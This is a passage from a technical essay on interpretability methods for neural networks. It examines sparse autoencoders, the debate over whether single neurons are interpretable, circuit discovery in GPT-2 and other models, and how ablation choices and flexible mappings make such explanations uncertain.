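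The latents come without names, so researchers typically show a language model the passages on which a latent is strongest and ask for a short description. They can score the description by asking a model to predict, from the description alone, where the latent will be active. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an automated pipeline of this kind for an 8-billion-parameter model. The quality of the labels varies. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, one entry for Qwen3-32B has the automatic label "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". One bad label proves little about the rest, but the method always returns a description, even when the latent has no clear meaning.

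Reconstructions are also imperfect, and the usual way of reporting the error makes it look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 when the SAE's output replaces the real activations and to 13 when zeros replace them. The SAE has "recovered" 10 of 11 points, or 91 per cent. Yet the remaining one-point increase in loss can be as large as the increase from training the model with far less computation, as in the GPT-4 case that Sharkey and colleagues cite. A 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also warned that the relation between an SAE's training loss and the usefulness of its latents is imperfect and may break down at scale.

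### What the penalty rewards

Two different dictionaries of four latents each can describe the toy network, whose activations are (a, a, b). The first has one latent for each value of a, with directions ±(1, 1, 0)/√2, and one for each value of b, with directions ±(0, 0, 1). The second has one latent for each of the four combinations of a and b, with directions (±1, ±1, ±1)/√3, where the first two signs always agree.

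| Dictionary | Active latents | Total strength | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b separately | 2 | √2 + 1 = 2.41 | 0 |
| Combinations of a and b | 1 | √3 = 1.73 | 0 |

An encoder can produce either set of strengths. For the combination a = b = 1, for example, ReLU(1.5·d·h − 0.87) equals √3 on that combination and zero on the other three. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the dictionary of combinations.

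The choice of dictionary affects what an interpreter would conclude. With the first dictionary, ablating a latent for a raises the network's loss from 0 to 0.5, and ablating a latent for b leaves it at 0, so the network clearly ignores b. With the second, ablating any of the four latents raises the loss to 0.25, so they all look equally important, and each is as much about b as about a. A careful researcher could still notice that the two latents with a = 1 have the same effect on the output and merge them. But she would learn this from the network's weights, because the SAE's objective contains no information about it.

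The problem is worse in this example than in most real cases, because a and b are always present, while SAEs are meant for properties that most inputs lack. If a and b were each absent (zero) on 99 per cent of inputs, independently of each other, a latent for their joint occurrence would reduce the average total strength by only about 0.3 per cent and would take up a place in the dictionary. The problem is more serious when properties regularly occur together, especially when one implies the other.

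Suppose every word that begins with S adds a direction s to the activations, and the word "short" also adds a perpendicular direction t of its own, both of length 1. A dictionary with latents for s and t has a total strength of 2 on "short". Replacing t with the combined direction (s + t)/√2 lowers this to 1.41, with no extra latent and no change on any other word. The penalty on total strength therefore favours a "begins with S" latent that is silent on "short". Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such gaps in real SAEs and named the effect absorption. They report that varying the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. In a related effect, splitting, a larger dictionary divides one latent into several. In a one-layer language model, a single latent for base64 text (computer data written as letters and digits) became three when researchers enlarged the dictionary.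 Splitting need not be an error, since a finer description can be as true as a coarse one, but it means that the number of latents for a concept depends on the dictionary's size at least as much as on the model.

### Different starting points and untrained models

If a dictionary is an inventory of what the model contains, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights, and matched their latents by the similarity of their directions. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. SAEs trained with the penalty were more stable than TopK ones. The toy network suggests one way this could happen. The penalty favours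 the dictionary of combinations, but either dictionary meets the TopK constraint with k = 2, so which one the SAE learns depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a complete and universal list of the features a model uses. The results seem to support at least that conclusion. In the terms used here, the presence of any particular latent is not a commitment of the model, although the space that several dictionaries jointly describe might be.

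A second check compares trained models with untrained ones. Researchers have fitted SAEs to transformers with random weights and found that the usual summary scores, including automatic ratings of how interpretable the latents are, often failed to distinguish these models from trained ones, although some latents of the trained models clearly reflected learned computation. One proposed explanation is that text already consists of many sparse properties in superposition, which a random network largely preserves. If so, an SAE can find a latent for a topic in a network that has learned nothing. Part of the SAE's score then comes from the data, a problem similar to the one Hewitt and Liang addressed with control tasks, which measured how much of a probe's score came from the probe itself.

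### SAEs against simpler methods

An unstable dictionary could still be useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They compared probes trained on SAE latents with ordinary probes trained on the raw activations, concentrating on conditions where clean, concept-like inputs ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets. But a researcher does not know in advance which method will do best, so the fair test is whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improves results when the best method is chosen on held-out data. Adding them brought no consistent gain.

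Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result in March 2025 as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on requests similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training set. Probes on about twenty latents fitted it and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations was also worse on unfamiliar requests. The reconstruction had therefore lost relevant information, so better labels or a better choice of latents could not have closed the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

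*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to bring a concept into its replies. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9, while steering with SAE latents averaged below 0.2. The choice of latents partly explains the low score. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that the latents that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that produce it in the output. After they filtered out latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labels. The argument continued into 2026 with a paper whose title, as quoted in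 *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

Defenders of SAEs make the more general reply that in all of these comparisons the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it, which gives a direct method an obvious advantage. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the distinction in their title accounts for most of the conflicting results. An SAE can suggest that a dataset contains a pattern nobody had labelled, or give auditors a lead on an objective that other researchers planted in a model. The reply is a good one despite the instability of SAEs, because a lead is useful even if another seed would have produced a different one. But when SAEs are used this way, a latent is a hypothesis that needs a separate test,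 and the absence of a latent shows very little.

### From what a latent tracks to what it does

Researchers commonly rank latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, then ablate or steer the top ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this ranking does not always predict the effect of the intervention. In one of their examples, the model Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

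They also prove that the difficulty is general. Natural inputs show how a model responds to the activations they produce, but an intervention may create activations that no input produces. For example, any score computed from activations and outputs on natural inputs must be the same for the toy network with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its equivalent with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0). Yet adding 1 to h1 alone raises the output by 0.5 in the first network and by 0.9 in the second. Collecting more natural inputs would not help us determine which network we have.

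With access to the weights, we can settle the question by calculating the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients with predictions from linear probes on four pairs of models and SAEs. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right direction of change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in only 17 to 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. This is probably partly because the probes read only the last position in the text, so they predict no change for a latent that is active only at earlier positions. Probes also give wrong predictions when the output responds nonlinearly to the activation, and when the size of an ablation varies from prompt to prompt along with the model's sensitivity.

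The proof matters most in practice when data are scarce. Guo and colleagues report that typical steering edits lie almost entirely outside the range of variation they observed, but they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which can span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions. The comparison of signs doesn't depend on this, and it is the stronger reason to prefer gradients for choosing latents. A gradient still measures only a small, immediate effect, not what the model would lose permanently.

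### Are single neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that neurons were a reasonable list of features all along. Cammarata had helped create the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 work that made famous a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

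The accepted interpretation of that neuron reportedly came from testing. If the neuron represented something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, other sleek things like snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars did. Cammarata looked at the same images again and saw a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his evidence that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, while a dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave it inactive. The earlier tests could rule out only the shared properties that researchers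 had thought to try, and it seems nobody had tried V shapes.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. The extracts in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, describe a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to some base64-encoded web addresses that contained "pr" words when decoded.

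Superposition should group features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, while recursive generalization should group features that the network treats as related. Some independent evidence suggests that researchers have overcounted unrelated meanings. If a neuron responds to both "lender" and "riverside", the standard measures count two concepts, but the neuron may be detecting the word "bank". Across models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neurons overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. A shared word is a shallower link between features than the V shape, but it still means the grouping isn't arbitrary.

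The essay's most quoted numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate poles, since they can have different meanings. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. For the much older GPT-2 XL, he judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, at OpenAI, he had been able to interpret only 1.7 per cent of that model's 307,200 neurons.

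The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, as *I Can See Everything* notes, because they concern different models and rest on different standards. In 2023 a neuron counted if a language model could predict its activations well from a short written explanation, which is a stricter test than "one main job, often with offshoots". Chance variation in a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way, so the doubt about the 70 per cent is almost entirely about what counts as one meaning.

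Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects on this point. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows why the two sides can agree on the data and still disagree. Each step in its chain is natural, but the first and last members have nothing visible in common. The chain satisfactorily explains how training produced the neuron, but the neuron's activation on a particular input could still mean several things, and a reader has to consult other neurons to choose between them.

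Nanda also worries about completeness, Hindustan Times reports, because it is easier to make sense of some of what a neuron does than to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron that looks harmless might mean something quite different in combination with another. The discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* distinguishes the claim that single neurons do more than one thing from the claim that interesting features are spread over more than one neuron. Cammarata's audit addresses the first claim. Even if every neuron had a single job, a concept such as deception might still exist only as a pattern across hundreds of them.

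Cammarata partly agrees. He expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a fine structure that nobody can know without looking. He also thinks that mapping the whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept from it, because understanding each neuron narrows the possible readings of its neighbours. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that claim highly speculative. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow, and until other researchers can apply its criteria to the same neurons, the percentages are one expert's judgement. I would put more weight on the V shape than on the audit, since anyone can check the V shape with new images.

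If Cammarata is right, a list of neurons has real advantages. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so they don't change with an SAE's random seed and leave no reconstruction error. But the toy network was clean in his sense from the start, with one meaning per unit, and those meanings didn't reveal the network's commitments.

### What a complete list would leave out

Much of this work rests on an assumption that Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind examined in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak version is that networks represent some, perhaps many, interpretable properties as directions, and results from SAEs and probes support it well. The strong version is, roughly, that a network's activations consist only of sums of such features and its computation only of their interactions, so a complete list of the features with a graph of their connections would explain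 the network.

In a counterexample familiar to interpretability researchers, a model has a direction for each of a thousand animals, all within a fifty-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. Some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which they also use for houses. We can write the activations as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but not as both at once, because each sum already accounts for the whole activation. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections if the dictionary contains animals, and a circuit that reads "elephant" has fifty if it contains attributes. Even if the attributes are the real units here, since this model can't represent an elephant apart from its usual attributes, the circuits that read the elephant direction still exist, and the graph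 of attributes makes them hard to recognise. We don't know how often real models are built like this.

Some features may not be single directions. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives the example of a rabbit in a vision model that takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A longer or more flexible list of features could include such cases, but it could not so easily capture regularities that have no entry of their own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example in *Brainstorms* (1978). A programmer said of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful for predicting play, but nothing in the program represented that rule, which was a consequence of everything else the program did.

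Grammar may be a similar case in language models. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for latents that detect grammatical errors. They used pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in a single word and cover thirteen grammatical phenomena. Their six models, from GPT-2 small to the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, gave the correct sentence the higher probability 74 to 80 per cent of the time. For each phenomenon, Hardy and Padó ablated the latents whose activity rose most on the incorrect sentences and compared the effect with that of ablating as many random latents.

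Removing a true error detector should make incorrect sentences more probable, leave the probability of correct sentences unchanged, and affect incorrect sentences more than correct ones. Depending on the model, between six and all thirteen phenomena met the first condition. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, met all three at the same layer with statistical significance. No latent worked as a detector across all thirteen phenomena.

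The third test is strict because its formula requires the ablated model to give the incorrect sentence the higher probability on average, so a latent can fail merely because the model still prefers good grammar. In the published GPT-2 figures, ablation moved the model's preference toward the incorrect sentences in twelve of the thirteen phenomena, and by more than the random control did. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), ablation raised the log-probability of incorrect sentences by 0.19 and of correct ones by 0.05, but the latents still failed the test. The selected latents therefore carry some information about errors. The second test is the greater obstacle, because ablating them usually changed the probabilities of the correct sentences too.

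Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have missed the right latents, that absorption may have hidden them, or that the detector may be spread over several layers. There may also be no detector. The probabilities a language model gives to all possible next words must add up to 1, so if it makes "are" very likely after "the keys to the cabinet", it makes "is" unlikely without representing "is" as an error.

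## Intervention evidence: circuits and tests of causal role

Hardy and Padó tested their candidate error detectors by switching them off, and amnesic probing does the same to whole properties. In such interventions, the researcher changes an activation while the network is running and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run on the same input. Since nothing else differs between the runs, the intervention must have caused any change in the output. Determining how much a part matters, or what it does, is harder.

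The toy network shows why. Its trained weights and the weights (1, 0, 0) compute the same function, and the table gives the network's loss with each after we set some of its units to zero.

| Units set to zero | Weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| h2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 |

With the trained weights, removing either h1 or h2 alone raises the loss by 0.25, but removing both raises it by 1, because the error doubles and the loss squares it. We therefore can't add up the effects of removing individual units to get the effect of removing them as a group. With the weights (1, 0, 0), h2 does nothing. A diagram of the parts that matter would contain two units for the first network and one for the second, although both networks give the same output on every input. Losing a altogether raises the loss by the same amount in both, as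 the bottom row shows.

### Finding a circuit by patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. The model was GPT-2 small, which is a transformer, like most language models since. At each position in the text, a transformer has a running list of activations called the residual stream, which every part of the network reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while MLP blocks, each a small network of neurons, work on one position at a time. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each.

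The task was to predict the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. To find out which heads matter, an experimenter can use activation patching:

1. She runs the model on the sentence and records its activations.
2. She does the same for a corrupted sentence, here one with three unrelated names.
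3. She runs the original sentence again, replacing one head's activation with its value from the corrupted run.
4. She measures the change in the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

Without patching, the logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. A large drop after a head is patched means the head carried information needed to choose between the names. Patching in the other direction, from the original run into the corrupted one, tests whether the head's information is enough to restore the right answer.

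An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so it doesn't show which later parts use the information. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which delivers the changed activation to selected later parts without passing through other heads. They started at the output and worked backwards. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, called Name Movers, attend to the right name and copy it. When Wang and colleagues passed the activations for a name through a Name Mover's weights, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Name Movers pick the right name because other heads, called S-Inhibition heads, make them attend less to the repeated name. The S-Inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repetition.

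The signal passed on by the detecting heads mostly encodes the position where the repeated name first occurred. Patching the signal to encode a different position lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as disabling the S-Inhibition heads did. Patching it to encode a different name at the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The signal works like a pointer in a computer program, so a list of the properties of names would not include it.

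The whole circuit has 26 heads. If GPT-2 uses it to find the right name by detecting the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence that mentioned John again lowered the figure to 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

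### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three standards. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when researchers ablate everything outside it. It is complete if the circuit and the whole model still perform about equally well after any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. It is minimal if removing any one part affects the circuit's performance, at least once some of the other parts are gone.

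We can apply these standards to the toy network by counting an output as right whenever it has the same sign as a. The circuit {h1} is perfectly faithful, because it outputs half of a, which has the same sign as a. But it is incomplete, because removing h1 from the circuit leaves nothing, whereas the network without h1 still gets every sign right. The circuit {h1, h2} is faithful, complete and minimal, since either unit matters once the other is missing. With h3 added, it is still faithful and complete but no longer minimal.

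The GPT-2 circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, missing it by 0.46. Every head in it changed the score by at least 1 per cent of its full value in some setting. The circuit did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the Name Movers, affected the circuit and the model about equally, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two differing by 3.09, by coincidence also 87 per cent of the full score. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out several classes of heads. It was more faithful, missing the model's score by only 0.1, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

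### Backup parts

Wang and colleagues also found a class of heads that they had not expected and that the simpler circuit lacked. When they removed all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, began to copy the name instead. They tentatively attributed these heads to dropout, a training technique that disables units at random and so trains the network to work without them.

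Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was its direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The other was the drop in that score when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. The drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also damage later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some MLP blocks that normally lower the score also lowered it less, which further reduced the damage. The compensation is usually partial,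 and McGrath and colleagues call their first examples largely anecdotal.

Duplication differs from backup, in which a second part contributes only when the first is removed. In the toy network, h2 contributes half of a whether or not h1 is present. For an example of backup, suppose a network has one copy of a, held in h1, and a later unit k that computes a − h1, and that its output is h1 + k. Normally k is zero on every input. Removing h1 makes k equal to a, so the loss stays at zero. The loss also stays at zero if only k is removed, but removing both raises it to 1. An experimenter who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither matters.

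### Automated search and attribution graphs

Finding the GPT-2 circuit took much manual work, and later methods automate the search. ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery (Conmy and colleagues, 2023), goes through a network's connections from the output back to the input, ablates each one, and permanently removes those whose ablation barely changes the output. The result can depend on the order in which the connections are tested. In the toy network, if only the sign counts, such a search discards whichever copy of *a* it tests first and keeps the other.

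Testing every part separately is also slow. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), estimates the effects of all parts at once. It multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the score, averaged over several points between the original and corrupted inputs. In the toy network, when a has shrunk to a fraction t of its normal size on the way to zero, the output is t·a and the slope of the loss with respect to h1 is (t − 1)a. Multiplying this by the total change in h1, which is −a, gives 1 − t, which averages 0.5 over the whole path. The estimate for h2 is the same. The two estimates add up to 1, the increase in loss from removing both units, but neither matches the increase of 0.25 from removing one. Using only the slope at the start would give zero, because the loss is flat at a perfect solution.

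In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built circuits from dictionary latents instead of attention heads. They trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the MLP blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing activations, and replaced the MLP blocks with them. For a given prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement model's activations match the original's exactly, and they fix each head's attention at its values from the original run. Each latent's direct effect on a later latent is then its activation times a fixed number. The researchers draw these effects as arrows in an attribution graph, prune it to the strongest paths, and group similar latents to simplify it.

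In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas and on to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to test it on the original model, where replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Anthropic's researchers reported that the replacement model by itself chose the same next word as the original only about half the time, and that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The correction terms have no interpretation, so a path may start from one and explain nothing. The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when the reason they are inactive matters. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graphs don't explain why a head attends to one word and not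 another. That would be a serious gap for the GPT-2 circuit, in which the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend.

### What to put in place of the missing part

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. Setting h1 to zero in the toy network lowers performance by 0.25. Replacing it with its value from a random input lowers performance by 0.5, because half the time the new value is the opposite of the right one and the output drops to zero.

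In GPT-2, the choice of replacement value also affects what the experiment tests. Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything the head contributes. Wang and colleagues instead used an average over sentences with other names, which removes the identity of the names but keeps whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in designing an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole parts of the model or single connections, and whether to do so at every position in the text. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices throughout.

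They then re-tested the GPT-2 circuit. Under other reasonable choices of method, its score of 87 per cent rose above 100, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did, or fell below 0, meaning that it favoured the wrong one. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100. The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100 per cent, but averaging the two percentages gives 137.5. The scores also varied widely between prompts, so an average near 100 may combine large errors in opposite directions.

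Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit unless the ablation method is also specified. Their evidence comes from small transformers compiled from known programs. One connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input, so the connection counts as necessary under zero ablation but not when its values are replaced with those from another input. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the answer key.

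Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, uses the hypothesis being tested to choose replacement values. A hypothesis about a network implies that some values inside it can be swapped for those from other inputs without harming performance, and the method makes all these swaps at once. If the toy network uses only a, and gets it through h1 and h2, we can replace h3 with its value from any input, and h1 and h2 with their values from any input with the same a. These swaps leave the loss at zero. The rival hypothesis that only h1 matters also allows us to take h2 from any input, which raises the loss to 0.5. Taking the whole output from a random input gives a loss of 2, so the rival hypothesis accounts for only 75 per cent of the network's performance.

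Causal scrubbing can test the claim that the network ignores b, which no list of features contains. But it can only refute claims that something doesn't matter. Someone who wrongly believed that b matters would allow fewer swaps, and all of them would be harmless. The method also takes a lot of computation. In its full form it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

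### Many explanations of one network

Even with the method fixed, several circuits may pass. In the toy network, six of the eight possible sets of units get every sign right, namely those that contain h1 or h2. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of this network computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and the units in any one of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in several ways.

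Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. The standard test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the algorithm on one input but give one of its variables the value it has on another input. They then make the corresponding swap in the network's activations and check whether the outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

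The test requires a map that says which activations correspond to which variable, and a flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. For example, one algorithm multiplies a by b to get u, then multiplies u by b. Because b² is 1, it outputs a. The toy network also outputs a, but it ignores b and multiplies nothing. A map can still align the two by defining u as h1·h3 and b as h3. If we replace u with the value u′ from another input, this map turns the pair (u′, b) back into the activations (u′b, u′b, b). The network then outputs u′b, as the algorithm does, so the alignment is perfect even though all the multiplication happened in the map.

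Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. If the maps may be arbitrarily nonlinear, almost any network aligns with almost any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, such as that each layer keeps different inputs distinct. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights and reached perfect alignment scores on the indirect-object task, even though those models cannot do the task.

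One remedy is to allow only linear maps. That eliminates the multiplying algorithm, since no linear combination of h1, h2 and h3 follows the product ab. But it assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, which is partly what researchers wanted to find out. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) instead require an explanation to match a model's internal steps as well as its outputs, and prefer the shortest one that does. This would favour "output a" over multiplying by b twice, but it would not help us choose between {h1} and {h2}, which are equally short. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that the length of an explanation depends on the reader's language and aims.

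A map is also more credible if it works on cases that played no part in fitting it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used this check when they studied whether language models represent the structure of a sentence. Adding up one vector per word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. Their hypothesis is that a network combines each word's vector f with a vector r for its role, such as subject or object, by multiplying every number in f by every number in r. The sum of the resulting grids then passes through a linear map:

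W(f1⊗r1 + f2⊗r2 + …) + constant.

If "cats" and the subject role are both (1, 0), and "dogs" and the object role are both (0, 1), then cats as subject and dogs as object fill the top left and bottom right of a two-by-two grid. Swapping the animals fills the other two corners instead.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the vectors and the linear map to a network's activations, then replaced the real representation with the formula's output. The networks they tested, including seven language models, behaved much as before. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A formula fitted only on sentences without "scientist" as the subject also worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. A map that had merely memorised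 combinations of words and roles would have failed on those sentences. This is good evidence that the models use something like roles, but other formulas might pass the same tests, and the edits don't show what a model would lose without this structure.

### Stable circuits and specific circuits

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examine whether the circuit for a task such as addition has the same parts from one example to the next, and whether it is specific to that task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring tenth of the model's parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained every part that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

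They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single neurons. The table gives their results with EAP-IG scores.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

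Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent, and for most tasks removing them did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, which is the usual standard for showing that a circuit matters. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much harm, because the circuits were largely the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the beginning-of-text token. A random control therefore isn't enough to show that a circuit is specific to a task, since removing parts that every task needs will also do more harm than removing random ones.

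Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. The indirect-object task was an exception to this specificity, since removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. Dictionary latents, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved much like neurons. The choice of scoring method also made a large difference. For the same task, circuits of heads and blocks found by EAP-IG and by a second method overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

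Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap between tasks may be a real property of the models, which could reuse general-purpose parts. Earlier researchers had found that 78 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also served a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. The overlap that Li and Subramani discuss weakens that inference, because the shared heads might be ones that most tasks need.

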